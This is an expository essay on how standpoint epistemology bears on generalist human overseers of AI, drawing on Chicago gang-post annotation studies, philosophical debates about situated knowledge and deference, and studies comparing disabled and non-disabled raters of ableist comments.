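# Standpoint knowledge and the limits of generalist overseers in detecting harm

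## What does it mean for an overseer to miss a harm?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer is anyone whose judgment of the system's output helps to test, train or correct it. A generalist overseer has general competence but no special knowledge of a given harm, while a matched overseer has experience or training relevant to it. Some harms are hard to recognise without that background. For example, a careful overseer from elsewhere may not realise that a phrase or gesture is a threat in a particular neighbourhood.

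Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, encountered this problem in Chicago. They wanted to build software to point violence outreach workers to posts worth their attention. They started from the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a self-identified gang member who died in 2014, and followed her connections to 200 users who suggested ties to a local gang or crew. This gave them 1,851 posts with images, by 173 people. Raters (people who label or score content; many papers say "annotators") then decided which of three labels fit each post. "Aggression" covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and plans for retaliation. "Loss" covered grief, trauma and the death or jailing of someone close. "Substance use" covered drugs other than alcohol and cigarettes.

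Two social work students and two local experts labelled every post. The students were better prepared than most outsiders would be. According to a companion paper by Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, they had worked with young people, studied the history of the local gangs, spent a week reading the accounts of twenty users and practised on 100 posts. The experts were a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there. A violence prevention organisation chose them because they knew the local language and gang activity. The researchers gave the experts no definitions of the three labels because they wanted to learn how the experts would define them.

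The raters largely agreed on loss and substance use, with correlations of 0.66 or higher both within and between the two groups (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 no relation). They agreed less on aggression, where the correlation was 0.38 between the groups, 0.54 between the two experts and 0.23 between the two students. The students marked aggression in only 2.9% and 4.8% of posts, while the experts marked it in 13.4% and 20.3%.

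To find out why, the researchers went through about a tenth of the disputed posts with the experts. Most often, the experts had recognised someone in the picture and knew the person's reputation or gang, or that the person was dead or in jail. One image showed hand-drawn faces, and the experts saw at once that each was a well-known local rapper who had died violently. Another showed a handmade card of the kind people make in prison and send home, which helped the experts read the photo as a post about loss. Hand signs also mattered, because "throwing up" a gang's sign signals affiliation with the gang and "throwing down" the sign insults it. Local knowledge could also make a post look milder. The students took a raised middle finger as disrespectful, but the experts took it as neutral.

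### Missed harms and false alarms

A missed harm is a harmful output that an overseer judges harmless. A false alarm is a harmless output that an overseer judges harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that an overseer catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that an overseer passes. Calculating either one requires a standard for what counts as harmful. Suppose the experts' labels are that standard, and a post counts as aggressive for a pair of raters if either of them marked it. The percentages that Patton and colleagues published then imply roughly these numbers of posts:

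| | Students marked aggression | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts marked aggression | 105 | 332 (missed harms) |
| Experts did not | 19 (false alarms) | 1,393 |

The students' sensitivity was about 24% and their specificity about 99%. They agreed with the experts on 81% of posts, but a rater who never marked anything as aggressive would have agreed with the experts on 76%.

The experts' labels are an unreliable standard. The two experts disagreed on 13.4% of posts, and the same arithmetic shows that one of them marked only half of the posts that the other called aggressive. The 24% figure is therefore rough and probably harsh. Disagreement between the experts does less to explain why, in 95% of the disputes over aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. But when a picture contained a joint and the groups disagreed about substance use, the students were nearly always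 the ones who applied the label.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each error from related work with other Chicago experts. One writer posted that he was "Jay Smokin", which looks like idle talk about marijuana. But Jay was a rival whom the writer had allegedly killed, and naming the drug after him was both a boast and an insult to Jay's gang. Another post seemed to deny involvement in a real killing but was a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk.

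Both kinds of error can do serious damage. Patton and colleagues mention a New York case in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. They also mention that law enforcement did not detect the social media threats made by Dylann Roof, who killed nine African American churchgoers in Charleston.

### Three reasons for disagreement

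Some of the Chicago disagreements were slips; the experts admitted they had occasionally clicked the wrong label. The rest came from missing facts, a lack of interpretive skill, or different values and stakes.

A missing fact is the easiest problem to fix. A student who is told that the faces in the drawing belong to dead rappers, or that a threatening line comes from a song, can correct her label immediately.

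Skill takes longer, because the reader has to know which details matter and how context changes their meaning. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, give a milder example. Among young gamers, "let him cook" can cheer a player on or make fun of him, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding messages. Philosophers call knowledge that people have because of their social position, place or experience situated knowledge, and standpoint theory is the tradition that discusses it most. Outsiders can learn at least some of it. One of the students who worked with Frey and colleagues had learned from the experts that a clapping-hands emoji can stand for shooting someone, and used this to work out a post that no expert had interpreted. The same research group later built a training app, and the Annenberg School for Communication, in *When Young People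 Make Threats on Social Media, Do They Mean It?*, reports that bias scores fell among the 60 teachers, 50 journalists and 30 law enforcement officials who tried it. That is encouraging, though a better score on a bias survey doesn't show that someone can read posts correctly.

People can judge a post differently because their values and stakes differ, without either misunderstanding it. Patton and colleagues suggest that overlooking a threat was a minor inconvenience for the students, who may have held back from flagging posts for fear of stereotyping young people of colour. For the experts, it could mean the death of someone they knew, so they may have preferred to flag too much. Insiders can be divided in the same way. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 study of reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has taken over for its own use), treats disagreement among community members as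 a defining feature of such language.

One way to classify a dispute between two raters is to ask whether they would still disagree if they knew the same facts and could read the post equally well. If they would agree, at least one of them made an error that a better-informed judge could have corrected. If they would still disagree, more information will not help, and somebody has to decide whose view of the risk should count.

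Psychologists draw a related distinction in signal detection theory, between how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily the judge reports one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers. In this theory, "sensitivity" means the ability to tell cases apart, not the percentage above. A rater who becomes more cautious catches more harms but also raises more false alarms, while one who learns something can catch more harms without raising more false alarms.

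The Chicago students probably both lacked knowledge and were slower to call something aggressive, and some of the gap may exist because the experts used their own idea of aggression. But the results for hand gestures suggest a lack of knowledge. Hand gestures appeared in 572 posts, and the students and experts were much more likely to disagree about those posts than about others. Yet a gesture did not measurably raise the chance that a student would mark a post as aggressive. If the students had understood the gestures and merely been reluctant to call them aggressive, we would expect them to have reacted at least a little. They did react to handguns, which anyone can recognise, and often disagreed with each other about them.

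Interpreting a single post can also require both facts and value judgments. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, discuss a post that curses the system, the state and the drug police, and adds a middle finger and a sad face. They settled on the label "loss", partly because someone close to the writer had recently been arrested, and partly because they judged that grief over institutional violence mattered more in the post than the insults did.

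### Where human judgment enters an AI system

Developers often use ratings like these to train a system, adjusting it until its output matches the labels or earns high scores, so the raters' blind spots can end up in the product. If the Chicago team had relied on the students alone, its software would have learned from hundreds of posts that the students had marked as harmless but the experts considered aggressive.

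People also judge systems after training. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make a system fail so that its builders can find and fix the failures. Zhong and colleagues did something like this to an earlier program that detected aggression in Chicago posts. When they inserted the word "a" into 800 posts, the program's classification changed from harmless to aggressive for about 3% of them. With "on" it was about 5%. Recognizing this as a failure took no local knowledge, but a red teamer would need a good deal of it to test the program on hand signs or nicknames.

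People monitor AI systems once they are in use, and the European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people watch what it does and intervene when necessary. They point out that intervening requires both the power to act and enough understanding to recognise that action is needed. A generalist looking at a thrown-down gang sign lacks that understanding.

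Developers hand part of this work to AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes how written principles can partly replace continuous human judgment, with an AI system giving the feedback. But people still have to write the principles, and they cannot include a sign of harm they have never heard of. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, also warns that neither a policy fixed in training nor a definition supplied in a prompt can track slang as it changes. Existing moderation tools do not make up for these gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five of them and found that their decisions depend more on the form of a message than on the behaviour behind it.

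Scalable oversight is research into how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. In one common proposal, debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Scalable oversight protocols are still mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision breaks down when a system works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

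In Chicago, the gap in expertise was between people, whereas researchers usually picture it as a gap between a person and a very capable machine. The posts were not difficult in any general sense, and the experts typically returned their labels within 48 hours.

### Why the overseer does not notice

A generalist who misses a harm of this sort usually does not know she has missed anything. Someone who opens a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics soon realises that she is lost and can ask for help. But the students looking at a hand sign had an interpretation that made sense, and nothing in the post indicated that it was incomplete.

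This defeats some of the usual safeguards. One is to have several people label the same item and look closely wherever they differ. But hand gestures caused no extra disagreement between the two students, so comparing their labels would have raised no suspicion. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably not have helped either. Another safeguard, which Gaube and colleagues mention as one way of dividing up the work, is to send borderline cases to a specialist, but this requires somebody to notice first that a case is borderline.

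High agreement between raters is weak reassurance too. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset of 4,936 Chicago posts. When two raters coded the same post, their agreement on aggression was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Experts later reviewed the 329 posts labelled as aggressive and marked 39 of those labels, or 12%, as controversial. This review could only find false alarms, so a threat mislabelled among the 3,873 "other" posts would have stayed there.

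People who have the relevant knowledge may not realise that others lack it. The formerly gang-involved young men whom Frey and colleagues hired did not at first see their knowledge as expertise. They had trouble telling which parts of it were common knowledge, and often left out what the researchers needed. The team overcame this by having the young men label posts alongside people who did not know their world.

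## What does standpoint epistemology claim, and can outsiders learn what insiders know?

Standpoint epistemology is a group of theories about how people's place in society affects what they know. Its best-known claim is that people with little power sometimes understand parts of social life better than powerful people do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the idea grew out of Hegel's analysis of master and slave, which suggested that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Lukács applied it to workers, who in their view understood capitalist exploitation better than factory owners did. Tilton and Toole note in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that Marx and Engels said little about the caring, cleaning and childbearing that make other work possible. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist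 scholars built their own version of the theory around that work.

Standpoint theorists were reacting to a common picture of knowledge. In *Science benefits from multiple standpoints*, Haslanger describes the traditional requirement that the evidence for a scientific claim be open, in principle, to anyone. Observers may need training, but who they are should not matter. Most standpoint theorists agree that there are facts to get right, but they deny that observers are interchangeable.

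Most versions of standpoint epistemology combine three claims: all knowledge is socially situated, some marginalised positions give people an advantage on some questions, and a standpoint is something people have to achieve.

### All knowledge is situated

The first claim, as Wylie (2003) states it in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that social location systematically shapes and limits what people know, including things they could not put into words. A social location is a person's place in a structure of work, money and power. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, stresses that it differs from a demographic category. People who work overnight share a social location whatever their race or sex, because they all sleep during the day and live in cities where few coffee shops are open at midnight.

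Milanovich borrows an example from the philosopher Briana Toole. Two students, Elsabeth and Janie, have classes at the top of a tall college building in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she waits for the lift, and then for someone to open a door that has no automatic button. When the college sends a survey on accessibility, she lists specific things to fix. Janie, who has never had to plan her way through the building, answers that things seem fine to her.

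The sociologist Dorothy Smith made a similar argument about her own discipline in 1974. As Harding explains in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Smith pointed out that women did most of the work of looking after people's bodies and the places where they lived, which freed men in the ruling groups to spend their time on abstract ideas. The better the women did this work, the more it looked to the men like part of nature instead of work. Women who became sociologists had to operate in both worlds. Smith attributed to them a "bifurcated consciousness," which Munro compares to a split personality.

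### Some positions bring an advantage

None of this implies that one person's view is better than another's. The controversial claim, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis, is that people at the margins of a society may know some things better than people at its centre.

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock gave a strong version of standpoint theory in 1983. She argued that when two groups lead fundamentally opposed material lives, each group's view of the world will be an inversion of the other's, and that where one group dominates the other, the rulers' vision will be "partial and perverse". *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025) treats this passage as the core of the theory.

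Harding's version is about method. When scientists check each other's work, they expose individual mistakes but not assumptions that everybody in the field shares. The two Chicago students had this problem. Neither could read the hand signs, so comparing their labels revealed nothing. Harding's remedy is to begin research with questions that arise from the lives of marginalised people, such as why women do most of the caring. Anyone can take up such a question, and the answer may lie outside those lives, for instance in the beliefs and habits of policymakers. She calls her standard "strong objectivity" because she thinks ordinary objectivity is too weak to achieve its own aims.

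The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote in 1986 about the "outsider within". Black women who worked as domestic servants saw white families up close without belonging to them. A Black woman who becomes a sociologist is in a similar position. She learns what her discipline considers normal, and she notices where this clashes with what she knows from her own life.

Wylie thinks any advantage insiders have depends on the question and the circumstances, and she draws on the philosopher Uma Narayan to explain its likely limits. Oppression often deprives people of education, so they may know exactly how it works from day to day without being able to explain its causes. Workers in a Mexican border factory, for example, know how their managers squeeze more work out of them but may not know why the owners moved the factory there from West Virginia.

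### A standpoint has to be achieved

Nearly all standpoint theorists distinguish a social location, which everybody has, from a standpoint, which takes work to develop, and they reject the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. For Milanovich, a standpoint is a political analysis of one or more social locations that explains how people in those locations come to know what they know and why others believe or ignore them. People usually develop a standpoint together. In the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement, for example, women compared their experiences and looked for patterns.

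By this definition, Elsabeth's survey answers do not show that she has a standpoint, because they come from moving through the building every day. She would be developing one if she asked why the college had accepted such a building, or came to see her shame about her body as something society had taught her. She might also realise that many trans students need safe, accessible toilets as much as she does, and work with them.

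Writers use "standpoint" inconsistently. In *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology* (2020), Toole treats a person's standpoint as determined by their social identity, which is closer to what Milanovich calls a location.

The distinction matters for recognising harm because much of the useful knowledge comes with the location alone. The Chicago experts did not need a theory of gang violence to recognise a dead rapper's face. Wylie notes that archaeologists who study gender, mainly women, have challenged sexist assumptions in almost every active area of research in their field. Yet nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. A standpoint matters more when a harm looks normal to everybody, including the people who suffer it.

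### Where the advantage comes from

Wylie illustrates the possible sources of advantage with Blanche, the heroine of Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker who takes a temporary job with a rich white family in North Carolina and gets caught up in a murder. The family talks in front of her as if she were not there, and she empties their bins and runs their errands, so she gets evidence that few white people in the town could get. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who hears from other domestic workers about the family's debts and feuds. She also has good reason to pay attention, because her safety depends on understanding her employers, while they lose nothing by misunderstanding her. She reads character quickly, a skill she has practised because her living has always depended on it.

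Neely wrote Blanche to be right, so the novel can illustrate these mechanisms but cannot show how often they work. Some of them are also plausible outside fiction. Tilton and Toole cite the philosopher Quill Kukla's point that women are more likely to see sexism, and people of colour to see racism, simply because such acts are more likely to happen in their presence. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds another mechanism, which she calls friction. A Black woman who meets a demeaning stereotype of Black women can compare it with herself and the women she knows. The mismatch is evidence against the stereotype and gives her a reason to look for a better account. White people may lack that evidence even when they spend time with Black people, who sometimes find it safer to act as the stereotype predicts.

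Experience also affects which explanations come to mind. Toole describes an experiment that researchers once used to argue that women are worse than men at spatial reasoning. Each woman had to sit in a dark room alone with a man she did not know. Toole suggests that the researchers failed to consider that the women might have been nervous.

Toole argues for a stronger claim, that social identity can make a difference even when two people have the same evidence. She imagines two women in Oklahoma City, Moira and June, who watch the same news report about Daniel Holtzclaw, a real police officer. At least 13 women, all but one of them Black, had accused him of sexual assault. The reporter mentions that many of the women delayed coming forward, and doubts their claims because of their criminal backgrounds. Moira, who is Black, concludes that the women are telling the truth and kept quiet because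 they expected nobody to believe them. June, who is white, concludes that she cannot know. A court later convicted Holtzclaw.

An obvious reply is that Moira knew something June did not: how people tend to treat Black women who report rape. Toole stipulates that Moira and June share all the relevant background beliefs, and she argues that attributing every disagreement to a difference in background would explain too much. But the belief that the women in the case had reason to expect disbelief is directly relevant, and it is hard to imagine June holding it firmly and still giving so much weight to their criminal records. Toole's other explanations are more persuasive. June may have the belief but not think of it at the right moment, or she may find it harder to imagine herself in the women's place. Toole also suggests that people in dominant positions worry more about believing something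 false, while people in marginal positions worry more about missing something true. If so, Moira and June differ partly in how much proof they require, a difference like the Chicago students' reluctance to call a post aggressive.

### Sexual harassment before it had a name

Sometimes nobody has the concept needed to understand a situation. Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until the mid-1970s. A senior professor kept making sexual advances to her, and the strain drove her to resign. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she did not know how to explain why she had left, so she cited personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down. Wood later met other women who had been through something similar, and they decided to call it "sexual harassment".

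Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "relating to interpretation"). A person suffers this kind of injustice when she cannot make an important part of her life understood because people like her have had too little say in shaping shared concepts. The professor had no word for his behaviour either, but this did not harm him and may well have protected him.

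The case suggests that asking people who suffer a harm about it may not be enough to identify it. If a surveyor had given Wood a list of workplace problems in 1973 and asked her to tick the ones she faced, none would have fitted. She knew that something was badly wrong and could have described it at length, but it took several women comparing their stories to produce a category. This is an example of what standpoint theorists mean when they call a standpoint an achievement. It is also a reason to let people describe a harm in their own words before asking them to choose from a list.

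Others could then learn the concept. As Toole puts it, women were for a time in a position to know facts that men were not, because the term had not yet spread to men. A manager of either sex who has learned the concept and seen some examples can recognise at least the clearer cases.

People can also refuse to learn. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where marginalised people have already developed the concepts they need, but people with more power decline to adopt them. A manager may have heard of sexual harassment and still call it flirting. Tilton connects this with Charles Mills's work on white ignorance, which holds that people protect their ignorance when the truth would disadvantage them. Another training course may achieve little with such a manager unless he has a reason to change his mind.

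### If all knowledge is partial, why prefer one view?

Standpoint theorists criticise mainstream science as biased, but they also hold that everyone sees the world from a particular social position, and it is unclear how they can consistently hold both views. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. The political theorist Susan Hekman raised a version of it in 1997, when she complained that standpoint theorists kept promising a more objective account of society without showing why their account would be more objective.

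Wylie replies that we can compare two views without a view from nowhere, by asking how well each one fits the evidence, whether it is consistent with itself and with what else we know, and how much it explains. Two maps of a city can both leave things out, and one can still be much better for planning a wheelchair route. She thinks only research can settle which social positions help with which questions. In her later *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2012), she adds that research communities should actively seek out the kinds of diversity relevant to their work, as a source of criticism.

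This is a good answer, but it gives up any general ranking of standpoints, so nobody can settle a dispute merely by pointing to who is more oppressed. Wylie also accepts that the virtues on her list compete with one another, and that the right balance depends on what the knowledge is for. When two groups agree about the facts but disagree about which ones matter, her method does not determine who is right.

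*Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It agrees with Collins that white male sociologists had missed important parts of social life, but argues that Black women's insights were especially valuable because sociology had left them out until then. The remedy it proposes is to include people with a wide range of experience. On this view, being marginalised is not itself an advantage, and a properly diverse field should have less to gain from any one group. Tilton would disagree, because the friction and incentives she describes last as long as the inequality does.

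Much of what happened in Chicago fits the simpler explanation that the experts knew local people and local slang, as a mechanic knows cars. Friction seems more relevant to harms such as demeaning stereotypes, which an outsider may have absorbed as common sense.

### Do members of a group share a view?

One objection to the idea of a "women's standpoint" is that women have no single thing in common that could give them special knowledge. A biological answer would be a form of essentialism, the view that some natural property makes people members of the group. Critics have often read standpoint theory as essentialist, and Wylie reports that Hartsock and Smith, who had been arguing about work and power, were appalled to be among the targets.

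Shared experience is a better answer, but a limited one, because women experience male domination differently depending on their race and class. Collins responded by describing a specifically Black feminist standpoint. Tilton and Toole observe that the same difficulty recurs, because Black women differ in class, sexuality and disability. If theorists keep dividing standpoints to account for such differences, they end up with one for each person.

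The achievement thesis offers a solution to this problem, which is why many theorists now speak of a feminist standpoint rather than a women's standpoint. Women with different lives can work out an analysis together, and their differences are useful because each can point out something the others have missed. This explains how a group might reach a shared view, but not what to do when its members still disagree.

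The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has proposed that a marginalised group's standpoint is whatever would win a majority vote among its members. He supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about voting. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Milanovich sees this danger in Bright's proposal, because oppression can distort the beliefs of the people who suffer it, all in the same direction. Milanovich cites an example from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in which a woman in rural India suffers violence from her partner and concludes, after talking to people around her, that this is normal. A poll of her community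 might well find that most people agree. The voters also would not be independent, since they would have learned the belief from each other.

Bright worries about who decides whether someone has done the right kind of critical reflection to achieve a standpoint. He suspects that those judged to have done it will be the people who agree with academics. Milanovich replies that a standpoint is always open to revision, and that an analysis fails if it does not represent the group's experience. Tilton and Toole advise caution about accusing anyone of holding false beliefs produced by oppression, because a marginalised person who disagrees with progressive opinion may have found a real mistake in it.

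These are sensible attitudes, but they do not provide an agreed test for choosing judges. Milanovich concedes that nobody has an undistorted position from which to identify other people's distortions, and Tilton leaves open how to judge whether someone has achieved a standpoint. Bright's rule is much easier to apply, and it is reasonable where most members of the group are likely to know the answer. Polling wheelchair users, for example, would be a good way to find out whether a building is hard to get around, but it would be less reliable on a question where they had all absorbed the same mistaken idea.

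### Can outsiders learn it?

Some standpoint theorists have written as if outsiders could never fully understand. Tilton, in *Philosophers' Imprint*, calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and reconstructs the argument for it. The first premise is that only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint. The second is that people without that standpoint face strict limits on what they can know about important matters. The conclusion is that people in dominant positions face those limits, however hard they try. Crasnow has explicitly endorsed the first premise, and Collins wrote that Black women's angle of vision was unavailable to others. Harding rejected the premise and held that men could achieve a feminist standpoint.

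Tilton's best argument against the thesis is a comparison of two white feminists from the 1970s. In her 1975 book on rape, Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control. But she also repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, and Angela Davis later criticised her for it. Gerda Lerner had attacked the same myth in 1972 and explained how it harmed Black women as well as Black men. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but it cannot have made the mistake inevitable, since Lerner avoided it.

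One such case refutes a claim that outsiders can never understand, but it doesn't show how many do. Lerner herself credited Black women with seeing the connection clearly and early. Tilton also objects that the thesis excuses powerful people, since nobody can blame them for failing to learn what they could not have learned. This is a reason to hope the thesis is false, but it isn't evidence against it.

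How much an outsider can learn depends on the kind of knowledge. An outsider can learn a fact from a sentence and a concept from an explanation with some examples, but other knowledge is harder to pass on. Kukla argues that some knowledge requires having a certain kind of body or daily life, such as a disabled person's sense of where a building will cause trouble, or a city dweller's ease in moving through a crowd. Tilton accepts this but regards such knowledge as part of a person's perspective. She thinks someone can understand how an oppressive system works without knowing what it feels like to live under it.

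That distinction helps a scholar writing about oppression more than it helps someone who has to spot a harm in a particular case and may lack the perception needed to do so. But perception is partly learnable. Milanovich imagines that Elsabeth hires an assistant who goes everywhere with her. By running into the same doors and broken lifts, rather than by being told about them, the assistant gradually starts to notice what Elsabeth notices. Toole thinks that imagining another person's point of view becomes harder as the social distance between two people grows, which would make the assistant's learning slower but not impossible. The Chicago student who used the clapping-hands emoji to interpret a post that the experts had failed to understand is a small real example of such learning.

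Philosophers disagree about how much effort outsiders need to make to learn what insiders know. Mariana Ortega recommends what María Lugones called "world-travelling", which means entering another group's life, learning its language and dealing with real people in it, but few people have time for this. Tilton replies that understanding comes in degrees, and that most people will gain some by questioning their own stereotypes, reading what marginalised people have written and talking with them.

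Ortega also describes the risk of "loving, knowing ignorance", in which white feminists read and cite women of colour, wish them well, and overestimate how much they have understood. Training might create a similar problem for generalist overseers. A short course might teach an overseer a few dozen slang terms but also persuade her that she no longer needs to ask anyone. So a trainer would need to test whether she can judge posts she has never seen, and whether she can tell which ones are beyond her.

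### Learning, consulting and deferring

If outsiders cannot learn something, they can still accept the word of people who know it. Tilton and Toole define deference as adopting someone else's judgment as one's own, and they distinguish two reasons for doing it. Most of us show practical deference to climate scientists, because we could in principle learn what they know but lack the time to study the climate. Pure deference is for cases in which we could not learn the truth ourselves.

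The philosophers Pearlman and Williams defend deferring to marginalised people about their own experience. In their example, a non-binary person tells someone who is not non-binary that marking gender-neutral toilets with mermaids and aliens is harmful, even if the designer meant well. Pearlman and Williams think the listener should ordinarily accept this, even without hearing any reasons.

Tilton and Toole object that the listener then has a correct verdict she does not understand. She cannot explain it, and she is unlikely to notice the same attitude in a different form. If she defers as a habit, she never learns, and the people she relies on, who already have plenty to do, have to keep working things out for her. Tilton and Toole recommend giving marginalised people's testimony special weight rather than deferring to it. The listener should treat a surprising claim as a reason to find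 out more, and should keep thinking for herself.

Their argument is strong if the aim is to make the listener wiser, but weaker if she has to get a particular decision right by a deadline. A listener who gives testimony "special weight" can still give it too little, especially if she lacks the background to see why it is true. The Chicago researchers could reasonably accept an expert's word that a hand sign was an insult and ask for the explanation afterwards.

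The theories therefore support different arrangements for overseers. If a generalist can learn the relevant facts and concepts, it makes sense to train her and let her decide. If she can learn to follow an insider's reasons but would not have thought of them herself, she should consult the insider and still make the decision. If the knowledge is out of her reach or would take too long to acquire, it makes sense to let the insider judge. Deferring to save time does not imply that outsiders can never understand. Deferring on a question of fact also does not settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

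Consulting an insider and handing over the decision both require finding the right person, which the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò sees as the main problem. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but objects to the custom of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. He describes a journalist named Helen who offered to give him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. The story concerned a kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood in which Táíwò had not grown up either. His parents had come to the United States from Nigeria under rules that favoured skilled workers, and this had helped him get the education he needed to become a professor. If he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he writes, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone.

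People who reach positions of influence tend to be the better-off members of their group, and the things that got them there also make them less typical of it. Deferring to them can hand control of the group's agenda to its most advantaged members, which Táíwò calls elite capture. He also thinks that suffering can make people wiser, but he would bet that it more often damages them, and he thinks it unfair to expect traumatised people to provide insight for everyone else. How well group membership predicts the relevant knowledge is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.

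Táíwò wants people to build new "rooms" in which those who live with a problem can investigate it alongside those who have other skills, rather than have outsiders trust their own judgment. He ended his conversation with Helen by suggesting that they write something together. His main example is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within about a month, residents were reporting discoloured, bad-smelling tap water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, maintained that the water was safe. It produced a report that kept the reported lead level within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples.

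The residents had good evidence that something was wrong, but nobody can see or smell lead in water. They worked with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and showed that the official report was false. Deferring to either the agency's trained experts or the residents with direct experience would have been a mistake if it meant nobody tested the water.

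## Do people from the affected group rate harm differently from others?

Researchers have compared how in-group raters, who belong to the group that the content concerns, and out-group raters, who do not, judge the same material. Their ratings often differ, though usually not by much, and sometimes the out-group raters see more harm.

### Disabled and non-disabled raters

Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. Much of it sounds friendly, so outsiders might easily overlook it. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments, mainly by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people had called something out as offensive. About two-thirds were implicitly ableist, such as praise for being "so brave" for living with a disability. The researchers added 25 non-ableist comments. Then 130 disabled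 and 60 non-disabled people in the United States read a definition of ableism and scored up to ten comments each on a ten-point scale. Four language models of the time scored all 200.

| Average ableism score | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
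| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Non-disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point lower than disabled raters did, but the two groups scored the other comments almost identically. This suggests that disabled raters were better at telling the two kinds apart, because if they were just quicker to call things ableist, they should have scored both kinds higher.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, however. Some of the 25 harmless comments, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, had nothing to do with disability, so hardly anyone would have got them wrong. Most of the ableist comments were in the study because disabled people had objected to them, so it isn't surprising that other disabled people objected too.

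The models erred in both directions. Gemini scored the ableist comments lower than non-disabled people did, while Claude scored both ableist and non-ableist comments higher than disabled people did. One comment pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 because it criticised ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Three toxicity classifiers, which are programs that score text for abuse, underrated the ableist comments much more than the models did. Their average toxicity scores were between 3.3 and 4.0, compared with 7.07 from disabled raters and 6.01 from non-disabled raters.

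### Disabled raters in India and the United States

A follow-up study, *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), had 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rate 100 of the comments, 85 of them labeled ableist, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Indian raters gave the ableist comments an average of 6.97, and the Americans gave them 6.47. The gap was wider on the other comments, which averaged 2.43 among the Indian raters and 1.12 among the Americans. The Indian raters scored both kinds of comment higher on average, but the Americans separated the two slightly better. However, the labels came from English-language social media and academic papers, which probably reflect American ideas of ableism more than Indian ones.

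The averages hide large differences between American and Indian raters on individual comments, in both directions. American raters gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, while Indian raters gave it 1.63 and tended to find such remarks encouraging. The Americans gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" only 0.67, since they thought it rude but no ruder to a disabled person than to anyone else. The Indian raters gave it 8.13, and one explained that such remarks can make disabled people wonder whether a partner stays out of pity. Only three to five people in each country rated each comment, so these figures are rough, but the raters' written explanations are consistent with them.

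Phutane and Vashistha describe the Indian raters as overlooking the condescension in some remarks, yet they treat the same people's ratings as the correct answers when assessing language models. At least one Indian participant seems to have noticed the condescension, writing that the speaker didn't understand disabled people's lives but was trying to be kind, and adding that "sometimes I do want to be commended". This participant had a different view of what matters, which more information about condescension would be unlikely to change.

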